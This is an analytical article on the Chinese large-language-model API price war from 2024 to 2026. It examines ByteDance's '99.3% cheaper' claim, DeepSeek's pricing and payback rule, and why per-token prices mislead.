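ByteDance's best-known claim was that Doubao Pro cost 99.3% less than the industry average. *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Starts Price War in China's Enterprise LLMs Sector* (Lv, 2024) reports that at the launch, Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, gave the average for models "with the same specifications" as 0.12 yuan per thousand tokens. That is 120 yuan per million, or 150 times Doubao Pro's input price of 0.8 yuan, so the percentage is correct if 120 yuan was the average.

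It almost certainly wasn't. "The same specifications" can hardly refer to the size of the model, because ByteDance didn't disclose how many parameters Doubao Pro had. The most natural reading is the 32,000-token limit. 53AI's list for 17 May includes seven models from other Chinese companies with that limit:

| Model | Company | Price (input / output) | How much lower Doubao Pro's input price was |
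|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max, long-text version | Alibaba | 120 / 120 | 99.3% |
| Hunyuan-pro | Tencent | 100 / 100 | 99.2% |
| abab6 | MiniMax | 100 / 100 | 99.2% |
| moonshot-v1-32k | Moonshot | 24 / 24 | 96.7% |
| Qwen-Plus | Alibaba | 20 / 20 | 96% |
| Hunyuan-standard | Tencent | 10 / 10 | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | 1 / 2 | 20% |

The average input price of these seven is about 54 yuan and the median is 24. The price ByteDance called the average was the highest of the seven. Wallstreetcn instead describes the 99.3% as a comparison with Alibaba's top Qwen model.

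Doubao Pro's input price was still 98.5% below the real average, and its output price was about 96% below. But DeepSeek had already been selling a model at nearly the same price for nine days. ByteDance charged 20% less than DeepSeek for input and no less for output.

The comparisons with OpenAI also depended on which GPT-4 price the companies used. ByteDance said Doubao Pro was 99.8% cheaper than GPT-4, which implies a GPT-4 price of roughly 400 yuan per million tokens. Alibaba said Qwen-Long cost one four-hundredth as much as GPT-4, which implies a GPT-4 price of 200 yuan. They were probably comparing against different versions of GPT-4, since OpenAI charged twice as much for the one that accepted longer texts.

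Both companies compared their prices with that of an old model. OpenAI released GPT-4o in the same week as ByteDance's launch, at $5 per million input tokens (Dong, 2024, *ByteDance surprises AI rivals with ultra-low-cost Doubao model*). That was about 36 yuan, so Qwen-Long cost about a seventieth as much as GPT-4o, and Doubao Pro about a forty-fifth. These ratios don't account for differences in answer quality.

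### The companies that did not join

01.AI most clearly refused to cut prices. According to Zheng, its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said on 21 May that the company would not change its prices because price wars end in losses for everyone. Its newest and best model, Yi-Large, stayed at 20 yuan per million tokens, but the company already sold cheaper models. According to 53AI, its small Yi-Spark cost 1 yuan, the same as Zhipu's entry-level model after Zhipu's cut.

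Global Times' *CEOs of China's AI startups hail rapid development in domestic market* (2024) reports that the chief executive of another start-up said in June that the company did not enter price wars without a strategy and put improving its own products first. But other start-up executives, at a Beijing conference that month, thought the price war would speed up the release of more advanced Chinese models, according to Cheng's *LLM price war sees cream rise to top* (2024).

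Huawei, which had far more money than any start-up, had not cut its prices either when CCID wrote its analysis. KrASIA, Zheng and Wallstreetcn do not name MiniMax or Baichuan among the companies that cut prices in May.

### What Moonshot did

Moonshot, the start-up behind the Kimi chatbot, did not join the price cuts in May. Its models cost between 12 and 60 yuan per million tokens, depending on how much text they could handle. Zheng reports that Moonshot was instead trying out optional tips from users.

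Moonshot made its first relevant change on 1 July, when it began a public test of context caching. Customers who repeatedly send the same long text, such as a company whose chatbot answers questions about one manual, can pay to store the text so that the system doesn't have to process it afresh each time. Moonshot said this could cut costs by up to 90%, but it left its ordinary API prices unchanged, according to Pandaily's *Moonshot AI Kimi 'Context Caching' Feature Starts Public Beta*.

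Moonshot then halved its cache storage fee on 7 August, from 10 yuan per million tokens per minute to 5, according to TMTPost's *MoonShot AI's Kimi Platform Slashes Cache Storage Costs by 50%* (2024). Moonshot AI's *Platform Changelog* lists the cut under 28 August alongside many other changes, probably because that entry summarizes several weeks' work. The 7 August date is more reliable, because Huanqiu's *月之暗面Kimi开放平台宣布:上下文缓存Cache存储费用降价50%* (2024) also reported the cut that day.

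The storage fee was one of three charges, and customers also paid to put a text into storage and again each time they used it. Storing a text of 100,000 tokens for an hour cost 60 yuan before the cut and 30 after it. Sending the same text to Moonshot's 128,000-token model without caching cost 6 yuan each time. Even without the other two charges, caching saved money only if a customer used the text more than ten times an hour before the cut, or more than five times after it.

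DeepSeek had made a similar change five days earlier, on 2 August, when it began storing repeated input on disk (DeepSeek, 2024). It charged $0.014 per million tokens for input it could reuse, a tenth of its normal input price. The timing suggests that Moonshot was responding to DeepSeek, but there is no direct evidence of this, and Moonshot had been testing its own service since July. Moonshot's August cut lowered prices only for customers who sent the same text more than once.

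### Who started the price war?

Reports from May 2024 give at least three different starting points for the price war. The South China Morning Post said on 15 May that ByteDance was "initiating a price war", and Lv's headline in Yicai the next day also credited ByteDance. On 22 May, however, Chen and Zheng, also writing for Yicai, traced the wave of cuts back to DeepSeek's release on 6 May. Caixin Global's *Alibaba Comes Out Fighting in China AI Price War With Drastic Discounts* (2024), a Bloomberg report, suggested the same day that the cuts by Alibaba and Baidu "could be the start" of a price war.

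By July 2024, people were calling DeepSeek the "Pinduoduo of AI", after the Chinese discount shopping app. In an interview that month, translated by ChinaTalk, the interviewer told DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that some saw the company as the industry's "catfish", a newcomer that stirs up everyone else. Liang replied that "we just accidentally became a catfish". He said DeepSeek had set its price based on its costs and was very surprised that others were so sensitive to it.

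The interviewer suggested that Zhipu had been the first to follow DeepSeek, but Liang disagreed. He said Zhipu had cut the price of only an entry-level product, while its models comparable to DeepSeek's remained expensive. In his view, ByteDance was the first to really follow, because it lowered the price of a flagship model to match DeepSeek's, and this made the other large companies cut their prices.

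Liang had an obvious interest in playing down DeepSeek's role in the price war, but the prices and dates mostly support his account. GLM-4 did stay at 100 yuan. None of the large internet companies cut prices in the nine days after DeepSeek's release, but Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all did within a week of ByteDance's launch. Alibaba's price of 0.5 yuan also looks like a response to ByteDance's 0.8, and *Alibaba Cloud Slashes Main AI Model Price by 97% to World's Lowest* (Chen, 2024) presented the cut as following the Doubao launch, without mentioning DeepSeek.

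The evidence that ByteDance was responding to DeepSeek is weaker. ByteDance had been preparing its models for about a year, and Tan attributed the price to changes in the model's structure and more efficient use of Volcano Engine's computers, so ByteDance might have launched at a low price anyway. But Doubao Pro's output price was exactly the same as DeepSeek's and its input price was just below, so ByteDance probably set its prices with DeepSeek's in mind.

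The reports differ on who started the price war, partly because they use "started" in different senses. DeepSeek was the first to offer a capable model at about 1 yuan, and ByteDance set off price competition at that level among the largest companies. Some price cuts came before both. In November 2023, Baidu changed how it counted tokens, which lowered its prices by about 20%, according to KrASIA. BusinessLIVE's *Chinese tech giants slash prices of language models* (2024), a Reuters report, described the May cuts as part of a cloud computing price war that had already lasted months. In February 2024, Alibaba had cut the prices of more than 100 cloud products by 20% to 55%.

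### The second round, in December

The next major round was over models that can read images as well as text. ByteDance introduced a Doubao model that could do this on 18 December 2024, at 3 yuan per million tokens. Tan said one yuan would pay for up to 284 high-definition images, according to The Star's *TikTok parent ByteDance intensifies China AI rivalry with 85% price cut* (2024). That is about 1,170 tokens per image.

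Alibaba responded on 31 December by cutting the prices of its Qwen-VL image-reading models by up to 85%. The best of them, Qwen-VL-Max, now cost 3 yuan, the same price ByteDance had announced thirteen days earlier. SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba Cloud announces aggressive LLM price cuts* (2025) nevertheless said the new price "vastly undercuts" competitors such as ByteDance.

ByteDance had again compared itself with an industry average, this time claiming to be 85% cheaper. At a price of 3 yuan, ByteDance's claim implies an average of 20 yuan. Qwen-VL-Max had also cost 20 yuan if it received Alibaba's maximum cut of 85%, so ByteDance's "average" may once more have been the price of Alibaba's top model.

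Reports called the December cut Alibaba's third of the year, but they counted different cuts. TechNode's *Alibaba Cloud slashes price of LLM assess for third time* (2025) started with the cloud discounts of 29 February and left out May. Global Times' *Chinese tech giants continue to slash prices of LLMs* (2025) counted May, September and December, which is the better list for language models. The 19 September cut lowered the prices of Alibaba's three main Qwen models.

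## Why did the large companies sell so cheaply?

Executives and journalists have given five main reasons for the price cuts of May 2024: lower costs, competition between near-identical products, the wish to sell cloud services, subsidies to win users, and the value of data and developers. Several can be true at once.

The possible explanations are hard to tell apart partly because "cost" has several meanings. Answering one more request on an otherwise idle machine costs little more than the electricity. The cost per token is higher if it includes a share of the machine's rent, and higher still if it includes research and salaries. A price can cover the electricity and rent but not the research, so people can disagree about whether a company is losing money at that price.

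### Lower costs

ByteDance said its costs had fallen, and DeepSeek-V2 had shown that large savings were possible. Confirming ByteDance's claim would require a cost figure or a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of a service), and the company gave neither at the launch.

In May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang, still doubted that the large companies ran their models as cheaply as DeepSeek did. He was guessing at their costs, but told investors that Alibaba's or Tencent's should be several times DeepSeek's, according to an unofficial Chinese transcript of the meeting. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, which began to circulate in July 2026. It is probably genuine, since Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a funding round, as ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes.

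Lower costs also don't explain the timing well. Baidu made two models free about four hours after Alibaba announced its cuts, which is too soon for running costs to have fallen. Alibaba and Tencent cut the input prices of their top models by about two thirds but left output prices unchanged, whereas a cheaper way of running a model would normally lower both. Cost savings explain ByteDance's launch price better than its rivals' cuts in response, because ByteDance had spent about a year preparing its models.

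### Near-identical products

Many of the models on sale in 2024 did much the same things, and economic theory predicts low prices in such markets. In 1883 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand argued that two sellers of the same product are enough to push its price down to the cost of supplying one more unit.

Suppose companies A and B sell access to equally good models. Serving a million tokens costs each company 1 yuan, and customers buy a billion tokens a day from whichever charges less.

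| A's price | B's price | A's sales | B's sales | A's daily profit | B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 yuan | 10 yuan | 500 | 500 | 4,500 yuan | 4,500 yuan |
| 9 yuan | 10 yuan | 1,000 | 0 | 8,000 yuan | 0 |
| 9 yuan | 8 yuan | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 7,000 yuan |
| 1 yuan | 1 yuan | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

At 10 yuan both companies do well, but A can almost double its profit by charging 9. B then has no customers, so it does better by charging 8. The cuts continue until both charge 1 yuan and make no profit. Neither can then cut its price further without losing money on every sale, or raise it without losing all its customers.

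The result changes if costs differ. If B spends 3 yuan to serve a million tokens and A still spends 1, A can charge 2.99, a price B can match only by losing money. A then takes every customer and earns 1,990 yuan a day.

Liang made a similar argument to his investors. He said a company that wants its AI business to take 5% of the world's GDP will lose to one that settles for 1%, which will lose to one that settles for 0.1%, until somebody takes too little to survive. In a partial translation by Momentum Works, he adds that labs differ only in time and cost, so none of them can earn windfall profits. His price floor is higher than Bertrand's, because a lab that charges only what it costs to serve requests can't pay for its next model.

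Prices in May 2024 fit this pattern fairly well. ByteDance undercut DeepSeek's input price and Alibaba undercut ByteDance's, all within 15 days. Models that were harder for customers to replace, such as Zhipu's GLM-4 and Baidu's Ernie 4.0, stayed expensive.

But Bertrand's argument doesn't explain why anyone would sell below cost. If Liang was right about the large companies' costs in 2024, they were in B's position and should have let the customers go. The argument also doesn't explain free models, unless serving them cost almost nothing.

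Bertrand's example also describes DeepSeek's later market poorly. In the example, a company that doubles its price loses every customer. Liang told investors that if DeepSeek doubled its prices, customers would use about as many tokens and revenue would nearly double. DeepSeek did raise its prices in August 2026, and by September its annualised revenue had risen from under $500 million to $1 billion, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. The models' continuing popularity also contributed to the increase, but customers evidently didn't leave in large numbers.

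### Selling models to sell cloud services

A cloud company may sell a model at or below cost because customers who come for the model may also rent servers and storage. Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Bet Big on AI to Boost Cloud Business* (2024) explains the price cuts this way. According to an AI-generated digest attached to the article, growth in China's corporate cloud market slowed from 15.9% in the first half of 2023 to 9.5% in the second. State-owned telecom companies were also catching up. China Telecom had overtaken Tencent and held 12.9% of the market for basic computing and storage, compared with 27.1% for Alibaba, 13.5% for Huawei and 8.7% for Tencent.

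AI models brought in little of a cloud company's revenue. Baidu's cloud revenue in the first quarter of 2024 was 4.7 billion yuan, and only 6.9% of it, or about 324 million yuan, came from AI models and other generative AI services. Even if Baidu had given all those services away, 7.4% growth in the rest of its cloud revenue would have made up for the lost sales. Baidu actually gave up much less, since it made only two light models free.

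The list of companies that cut prices mostly supports the cloud explanation. ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all had cloud units, while 01.AI and Moonshot, which held their prices in May, did not. But Huawei had the country's second-largest cloud business and did not cut its prices, and Zhipu cut the price of its entry-level model without having a large cloud business.

The best test would be to count how many customers of a cheap model went on to buy other services, but the companies' accounts don't normally show this. Total cloud revenue is a weak substitute because it also depends on the economy and the price of servers. Alibaba had also cut its prices for ordinary cloud products in February 2024, so each new cloud customer was worth less than before.

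### Subsidies to win users

In July 2024, Liang said in the interview translated by ChinaTalk that the large companies' price cuts had turned into "the familiar subsidy-burning logic of the internet era."

Fortune (2024) treated the AI price cuts as part of Chinese companies' habit of cutting prices to take market share. The best-known example is ride-hailing. In 2014, Didi, backed by Tencent, and Kuaidi, backed by Alibaba, spent heavily on discounts for passengers and bonuses for drivers, and they merged the next year. Food delivery companies fought in much the same way. Chatbot users did move quickly to a new product. ByteDance released Doubao in August 2023, and by May 2024 it had more monthly users on Apple devices than Baidu's Ernie Bot.

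A cloud company that sells model access at a loss recovers the money by selling something else, but a company that subsidises rides has to charge more for rides later. Raising prices later works only if the users stay or the competitors give up. API customers are harder to keep than passengers because a developer can often switch models by changing a few lines of code, and the competitors were some of the richest companies in China.

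Moonshot's experience with its Kimi chatbot suggests that users gained through paid promotion don't stay. The company had been spending more than 700 million yuan a year to acquire users. After it stopped, Kimi's monthly users fell from 21.65 million to 9.03 million, according to Huxiu's *K3涨价5倍、估值半年翻7倍* (2026). Moonshot had spent the money on promotion rather than lower API prices, but it had hoped for the same kind of loyalty as the companies that cut prices.

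There is no direct proof that the large companies sold below cost in 2024. A free model certainly brings in less than it costs to run, but the free models were small. Liang's remark is an inference from his belief about his competitors' costs. The clearest sign of below-cost selling came later, from the start-up Zhipu. Its gross margin on cloud access to its models turned negative in the first half of 2025 and recovered to 22.4% in the second half.

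The Wire China reported that in 2026 Alibaba was selling programmers a plan that allowed up to 90,000 requests a month for about 200 yuan. It released only a small batch of subscriptions each day, and these sold out within minutes. If each request used 10,000 tokens, which is modest for a programming tool, a customer who used the whole allowance would pay 0.22 yuan per million tokens. That is less than half of what Alibaba charged for Qwen-Long input after its 2024 price cut. Most subscribers presumably used much less than their allowance. Still, the limit on sales is some evidence that Alibaba was losing money on some subscribers, though it may instead have been short of chips.

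Some people in the industry disliked the low prices. The Wire China reports that Fuli Luo, the head of Xiaomi's language model team, warned other developers "against racing to the bottom on pricing." Xiaomi itself cut the prices of its MiMo-V2.5 models by up to 99% in May 2026.

### Data and developers

Heavy use might be worth paying for even if the lab never raises its prices. Developers who build their products on a model may keep using it, and the lab learns from their requests what people want and where the model fails.

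Use certainly grew. According to figures from China's National Data Administration, cited in Fortune (2026), it rose 1,400-fold, from 100 billion tokens a day at the start of 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026. Lower prices must have helped, but so did better models, and newer systems also use many more tokens for each task. Liang believed that by 2026 a further price cut would add little demand because everyone could already afford DeepSeek.

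There is little evidence that the companies cut prices to obtain users' data. Liang told investors that DeepSeek's chatbot users were purely a cost for now, although they might be useful one day. He also said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, and he named high-quality labelled data as one of the main gaps between Chinese and American labs. If ordinary use supplied the data a lab needs most, DeepSeek probably wouldn't have its best people producing it by hand. Business customers also often forbid suppliers from training on their documents.

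The argument about developers is stronger, especially for labs that publish open weights. Wendy Chang of MERICS describes wide availability and very low token prices as a bid for global market share that may not bring profits right away. A lab that publishes open weights may never collect those profits, because other companies can host its model without paying the lab.

Investors, however, may reward a lab for being popular. Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵？* (2026) reports the research firm Rhodium's calculations of each lab's valuation as a multiple of its annualized revenue (the latest month times twelve). DeepSeek was valued at about 163 times its revenue and Moonshot at 50 times, compared with 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. Huxiu interprets this as investors paying in advance for use that had not yet turned into revenue. Such valuations give a start-up a reason to put use ahead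 of income, but they matter less to Alibaba or Tencent, whose share prices depend mostly on their other businesses.

### Pricing from cost and pricing from position

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026) describes two ways the companies set prices, starting either from their costs or from the position they want in the market. It adapts an article that Zhu Yingli wrote for the Chinese business outlet LatePost, based on public information and conversations with employees who sell models.

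A company that bases its prices on cost adds the profit it wants to what it spends on computing, networks, storage and maintenance. It does not count research, sales or salaries. Zhou gives DeepSeek and Xiaomi as examples.

Most other labs set prices mainly by how their model compares with others, though they also measure what it costs to run under realistic loads. Several departments agree on a price band after reviewing independent test results, feedback from trial customers and the company's business goals. One employee told LatePost that the decision is essentially about "model positioning".

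Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 at 100 yuan per million output tokens, almost five times the price of K2.5. Huxiu took this as a sign that Moonshot no longer wanted customers to compare it with cheap Chinese models. At about $15, K3 cost half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and less than a third as much as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

A high price doesn't have to mean a high profit. Zhou cites a test by Openzeka, an Nvidia distributor, in which a server with eight B300 chips processed 4.05 million input tokens and as many output tokens an hour. Renting such a server at $8.99 per chip per hour costs about $72 an hour, or nearly $18 for a million tokens of each kind. Moonshot's list price for the same amount on K3 was 120 yuan, also about $18. Moonshot surely pays less than that rent and probably runs the model more efficiently, but its profit margin on K3 may well be lower than DeepSeek's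 on its much cheaper models.

ByteDance's and Alibaba's announcements in 2024 look like pricing from position, since both companies set their input prices just below a competitor's.

### DeepSeek's ten-month rule

Liang told investors that DeepSeek sets its API prices to recover the cost of new equipment in ten months. He called this a reasonable profit and said DeepSeek could earn more at higher prices.

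Suppose a group of servers costs 6 million yuan. To pay for itself in ten months, it has to bring in 600,000 yuan a month. If it lasts five years, it brings in 36 million yuan, six times its price. Spread over the same sixty months, the purchase costs 100,000 yuan a month, which leaves a gross profit of 500,000, or 83.3% of revenue. In general,

gross margin = 1 − (payback time ÷ useful life) = 1 − 10/60 = 83.3%.

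Liang called this a "sixfold" profit. Strictly, revenue is six times the cost and profit is five times.

The margin depends heavily on how long the machines last. Liang mentioned accounting periods of three and five years, and with three years the margin falls to 72%. The formula leaves out electricity, networks and maintenance. If these cost as much each month as the equipment does, the five-year margin falls to 67%. The formula also assumes that old machines earn as much as new ones, but Liang expected the sixfold return to shrink to fourfold or threefold.

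DeepSeek's gross margin on API sales was 82.9% in the first seven months of 2026, according to 张's *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*, which relays reporting by The Information and Bloomberg. This figure nearly matches the rule's estimate, partly by luck, since the real accounts should include running costs that the rule leaves out. But the match makes a five-year period more likely than a three-year one and supports the general size of the estimated margin.

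DeepSeek disclosed a similar figure in early 2025. It put the cost of running its V3 and R1 models for a day at $87,072 and its "theoretical" revenue at $562,027, according to Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins*. That is a profit of 545% of cost, or 84.5% of revenue. Beliūnas (2026), in *DeepSeek's leaked investor call*, takes the similarity to the sixfold rule as a sign that the transcript is accurate. But the 2025 calculation used an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour instead of the purchase price of the machines, and it counted free use as if it were paid. DeepSeek said its actual revenue was "substantially lower".

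DeepSeek doesn't set prices by cost alone. Liang said the company first priced one model high because it feared too much demand. It later cut the price to a quarter, and the staff cheered. The model was probably V4-Pro, since Caixin's *DeepSeek Cuts Flagship AI Model Prices by 75% as Funding Round Looms* (2026) reports that DeepSeek made a discount of that size permanent on 22 May 2026. If the lower price met the ten-month rule, the original price would have recovered the cost of the equipment in two and a half months, with a gross margin of about 96%. Since August, DeepSeek has also charged half as much at quiet times as at busy ones, to earn some revenue from machines that would otherwise be idle.

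### Were DeepSeek's prices subsidised?

DeepSeek's gross margin was about 83% in 2026, so it was not selling API access below the cost of providing it. That doesn't show whether the same was true in May 2024, when DeepSeek had different models and far fewer customers. Liang said at the time that the company neither subsidised its prices nor made exorbitant profits.

The company as a whole still made a net loss of 715 million yuan over the seven months, according to 张, on revenue of 475 million and an overall gross margin of 44.6%. The direct costs of all services were therefore about 263 million yuan. If nearly all the revenue came from the API, serving those customers cost only about 81 million, and most of the other 182 million presumably went on the free chatbot, which paying API customers were therefore subsidising. Research, salaries and other expenses came to roughly 927 million yuan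 more, almost twice the revenue, and investors' money had to cover the loss.

Liang thought that revenue of $1 billion would cover research and every other expense and make the company's cash flow positive. At an 82.9% margin, $1 billion a year leaves about $830 million, well above the roughly $280 million a year that DeepSeek was spending on the chatbot and the other expenses. But it also spent about 11 billion yuan, or $1.6 billion, on buying and renting computing equipment in those seven months. At that rate of expansion, it would still need outside money even if it reported a profit.

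DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a cloud company can host the same model and try to undercut it. Liang said that DeepSeek's prices left such hosts no profit, whereas a lab that charged a hundred times its costs would lose customers to a host whose costs were twenty times as high. Zhou reports that Tencent Cloud nevertheless cut its prices for DeepSeek-V4 by up to 97.5% in June 2026. The ten-month rule implies that DeepSeek charges six times its costs, so if Tencent matched DeepSeek's price with costs three times as high, it would still keep half of its revenue as gross profit. It would sell at a loss only if its costs were more than six times DeepSeek's, and Liang said only "several times".

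## Did the low prices last?

Chinese list prices mostly drifted down in 2025, rose in early 2026, dropped sharply in May and June, and rose again over the summer. In the spring of 2026, DeepSeek was again selling a model at DeepSeek-V2's old dollar price of 14 cents per million input tokens and 28 cents per million output tokens. By July, Moonshot was charging 100 yuan per million output tokens for Kimi K3, as much as Tencent and Zhipu had charged for their top models in May 2024. Both new models were far better than anything on sale in 2024, so customers got a much better model for the same price.

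### Free chatbots and night rates in 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and its free chatbot quickly became very popular. Baidu was then charging 59.9 yuan a month for the best version of Ernie Bot. On 13 February it announced that Ernie Bot would be free from 1 April, and later moved the date up to 16 March. The timing suggests that Baidu was responding to DeepSeek, though its costs may also have fallen. The change applied only to chatbot users, and businesses still paid by the token.

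DeepSeek itself raised its prices. It had launched V3 in December 2024 at V2's price of 1 yuan for input and 2 for output, but only as a temporary offer. On 8 February 2025, the price rose to 2 yuan for input and 8 for output. Later that month, DeepSeek began discounting V3 by half and R1 by three quarters between 00:30 and 08:30 Beijing time. The discounts brought in some revenue from servers that would otherwise have been idle.

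The night discount ended in September, when DeepSeek also moved to a single set of prices, 4 yuan for input and 12 for output. Three weeks later it released V3.2-Exp, which cost less to run on long texts, and cut prices to 2 yuan for input and 3 for output.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, monitored 42 model services on 13 platforms that year and found that prices across the market fell gradually, according to Software Engineering 3.0 Era's *2025 Large Model Service Performance Report*.

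### The rises of early 2026

Prices began to rise in early 2026. Zhipu raised its prices three times, starting in February with an increase of at least 30% for its programming subscription. It had more reason than most labs to do so, because it had sold cloud access to its models at a loss in the first half of 2025 and had answered to public shareholders since listing in Hong Kong in January 2026.

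Demand was also growing faster than the supply of chips. Programming tools and other agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks, use far more tokens than chatbots. Pan Helin, an adviser to the industry ministry, spoke of a "token supply-demand imbalance" in Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026). A company that can't serve all its customers gains little by cutting prices to attract more.

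### The cuts of May and June

DeepSeek released two V4 models in April 2026. The smaller, V4-Flash, sold at V2's old price. The larger, V4-Pro, cost $1.74 for input and $3.48 for output, according to Apidog, a company that sells software for working with APIs. A permanent 75% cut in May lowered those prices to about 44 cents and 87 cents.

The price of cached input, which the system has already processed and can reuse, fell much further. Apidog put the launch discount at 80% to 90%, which implies a launch price of at least 17 cents. After the May cut, DeepSeek charged about a third of a cent, roughly 98% less. Tencent Cloud's cut of "up to 97.5%" on the same models probably also refers to cached input. The largest percentage cuts of 2026 therefore require the same caution as those of 2024.

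Other companies followed DeepSeek within weeks. Xiaomi cut the prices of its MiMo-V2.5 models by up to 99%. Jiang (2026) reports in *AI for less* that Tencent took nearly 70% off Hy-MT2-Pro, MiniMax halved the price of its new M3 models, and Alibaba offered Qwen3.7-Max at half price during a shopping festival. ByteDance launched a small video model at half the price of the standard version. Alibaba's discount was a temporary promotion, however, and ByteDance's low price was for a new, lesser product.

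Analysts at Bank of America Securities attributed the June cuts to "limited capability gaps" between Chinese models, much the same explanation as in 2024. A technician at a Beijing AI company, speaking to Global Times, instead pointed to cheaper chips and electricity and better software, and said V4 needed only 27% of the computing power of DeepSeek's previous generation. That could explain a low launch price, but DeepSeek cut the price of V4-Pro by 75% in May, and the model was the same one it had released in April.

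An unnamed industry insider told the same newspaper that DeepSeek's prices were close to the cost of electricity. This is hard to believe of its prices overall, given its gross margin of about 83% on API sales. It might be true of the price for cached input.

### Peak-hour prices and Kimi K3

On 29 June DeepSeek told subscribers that it would double its V4 prices during Chinese office hours. V4-Pro's output price would rise from 6 yuan to 12 between 9 a.m. and noon and between 2 and 6 p.m., according to Jiang (2026), in *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*. DeepSeek said the change would distribute resources better and make the service more stable. Higher prices at busy times encourage customers to move work that can wait, such as processing a large archive, to the evening, so DeepSeek needs fewer machines at peak times.

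The actual increase was much larger. When the new prices took effect on 16 August, V4-Pro's off-peak output price rose to $1.98 (about 13.4 yuan), more than twice the old price for any hour of the day and higher than the peak price DeepSeek had planned in June. DeepSeek (2026) nevertheless emphasised in its announcement that off-peak rates were 50% below peak rates.

| Date | Model | Input, dollars per million tokens | Output, dollars per million tokens |
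|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | V2 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| February 2025 | V3 | 0.27 | 1.10 |
| Early September 2025 | V3.1 | 0.56 | 1.68 |
| Late September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| April 2026 | V4-Flash | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| April 2026 | V4-Pro | 1.74 | 3.48 |
| May 2026 | V4-Pro | 0.435 | 0.87 |
| August 2026 | V4-Flash, off-peak / peak | 0.22 / 0.44 | 0.66 / 1.32 |
| August 2026 | V4-Pro, off-peak / peak | 0.66 / 1.32 | 1.98 / 3.96 |

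V4-Pro's peak output price was 14% higher than its launch price, so for customers who worked in Chinese office hours, the 75% cut had lasted less than three months. The peak rate applies only during those office hours from Monday to Friday, according to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, for a total of 35 of the week's 168 hours. A customer who used V4-Pro evenly through the week would pay an average of $2.39 per million output tokens, 2.7 times the May price. American customers avoid the peak rate during their working day because Chinese office hours fall in their evening and night. European mornings overlap with the Chinese afternoon.

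Scarce capacity explains this increase better than cost does. If the May price already met Liang's ten-month payback rule, the August price was far above what the rule required. Liang had also told investors that customers would keep buying if the price doubled.

Customers could still choose V4-Flash for a few yuan, so Moonshot's high price for Kimi K3, set a month earlier, doesn't show that competition had weakened across the market. In October 2026, Chinese labs mostly priced their new models the same as the ones they replaced.

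### The doubled average

An average that CAICT published in October 2026 seems to show that the low prices did not last. The price of Chinese models rose 98%, from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026, according to 第一财经's *中国信通院：2026年词元服务价格明显回升* (2026). The unit is presumably yuan per million tokens.

The average is "normalised", meaning CAICT converted the companies' different ways of charging to a common basis. The Shanghai news site The Paper explains the term this way in a fuller account, which the science news site ScienceNet republished as *信通院报告：大模型价格回升明显，词元价格翻倍* (2026), but doesn't give the mix of input and output that CAICT assumed. The average depends heavily on that mix. V4-Pro's off-peak prices, for example, average about 9 yuan with equal input and output, but 5.3 yuan with ten input tokens for every output token.

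An average can also double without any company raising a price. If a platform sells two models, at 5 and 9 yuan, and adds a more powerful one at 26, the average rises from 7 yuan to 13.3, although a customer who keeps using the old models pays the same as before. Something like this certainly happened in 2026, when CAICT was largely measuring a new set of products. By August almost half of the models it monitored could handle a million tokens at a time, and 95.7% could handle at least 200,000, up more than 76 percentage points from the end of 2025.

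The new models also generated text about twice as fast, averaging 78 tokens a second in August compared with 38 in 2025. But customers waited longer for an answer to begin, 1.26 seconds instead of 0.78.

The figure of 13.46 yuan per million tokens overstates what customers typically paid. CAICT put Chinese use at about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, nearly four times as much as in December. At that price, they would cost 6.7 billion yuan a day, or about 2.5 trillion yuan ($360 billion) a year. DeepSeek's revenue for seven months was less than half a billion yuan. Most of the tokens must have been free, cached, heavily discounted or used inside the companies that ran the models.

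Prices had also risen abroad. CAICT put the price of typical foreign models released in 2026 at 117.8 yuan, almost nine times the Chinese average. That figure covers only new models, which tend to be expensive, so it probably overstates the gap between all foreign and all Chinese models on sale.

### Why the price of a token misleads

Models use very different numbers of tokens for the same task, such as fixing a bug or summarising a contract, so the price per token alone doesn't determine what a customer pays. In *词元该如何定价？读懂智能时代的新“水电”* (2026), an article for the state news agency Xinhua, CAICT engineer Wang Yuntao compares this to two taxi drivers who charge the same per kilometre, one of whom takes a longer route.

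Wang cites a press investigation in which several platforms used the same model to solve a school puzzle about chickens and rabbits in a cage. The highest token count was ten times the lowest. Platforms add their own hidden instructions to a request and handle the earlier conversation differently. The same sentence can also take several times as many tokens in one model as in another, because each model divides text in its own way.

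The number of tokens can vary even for one model on one platform. DeepSeek lets customers choose low, high or maximum reasoning effort for V4-Pro and V4-Flash. The price per token stays the same, but customers pay for more tokens when the model reasons for longer.

A fairer comparison uses the cost of a completed task:

cost per completed task = (tokens used × price per token) ÷ share of attempts that succeed.

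The division assumes that the customer notices a failure and tries again. The example below uses DeepSeek's real off-peak output prices and leaves out the cost of input tokens. The token counts and success rates are assumptions.

| | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $0.66 | $1.98 |
| Tokens per attempt (assumed) | 30,000 | 12,000 |
| Cost per attempt | 1.98 cents | 2.38 cents |
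| Attempts that succeed (assumed) | 60% | 90% |
| Cost per completed task | 3.30 cents | 2.64 cents |

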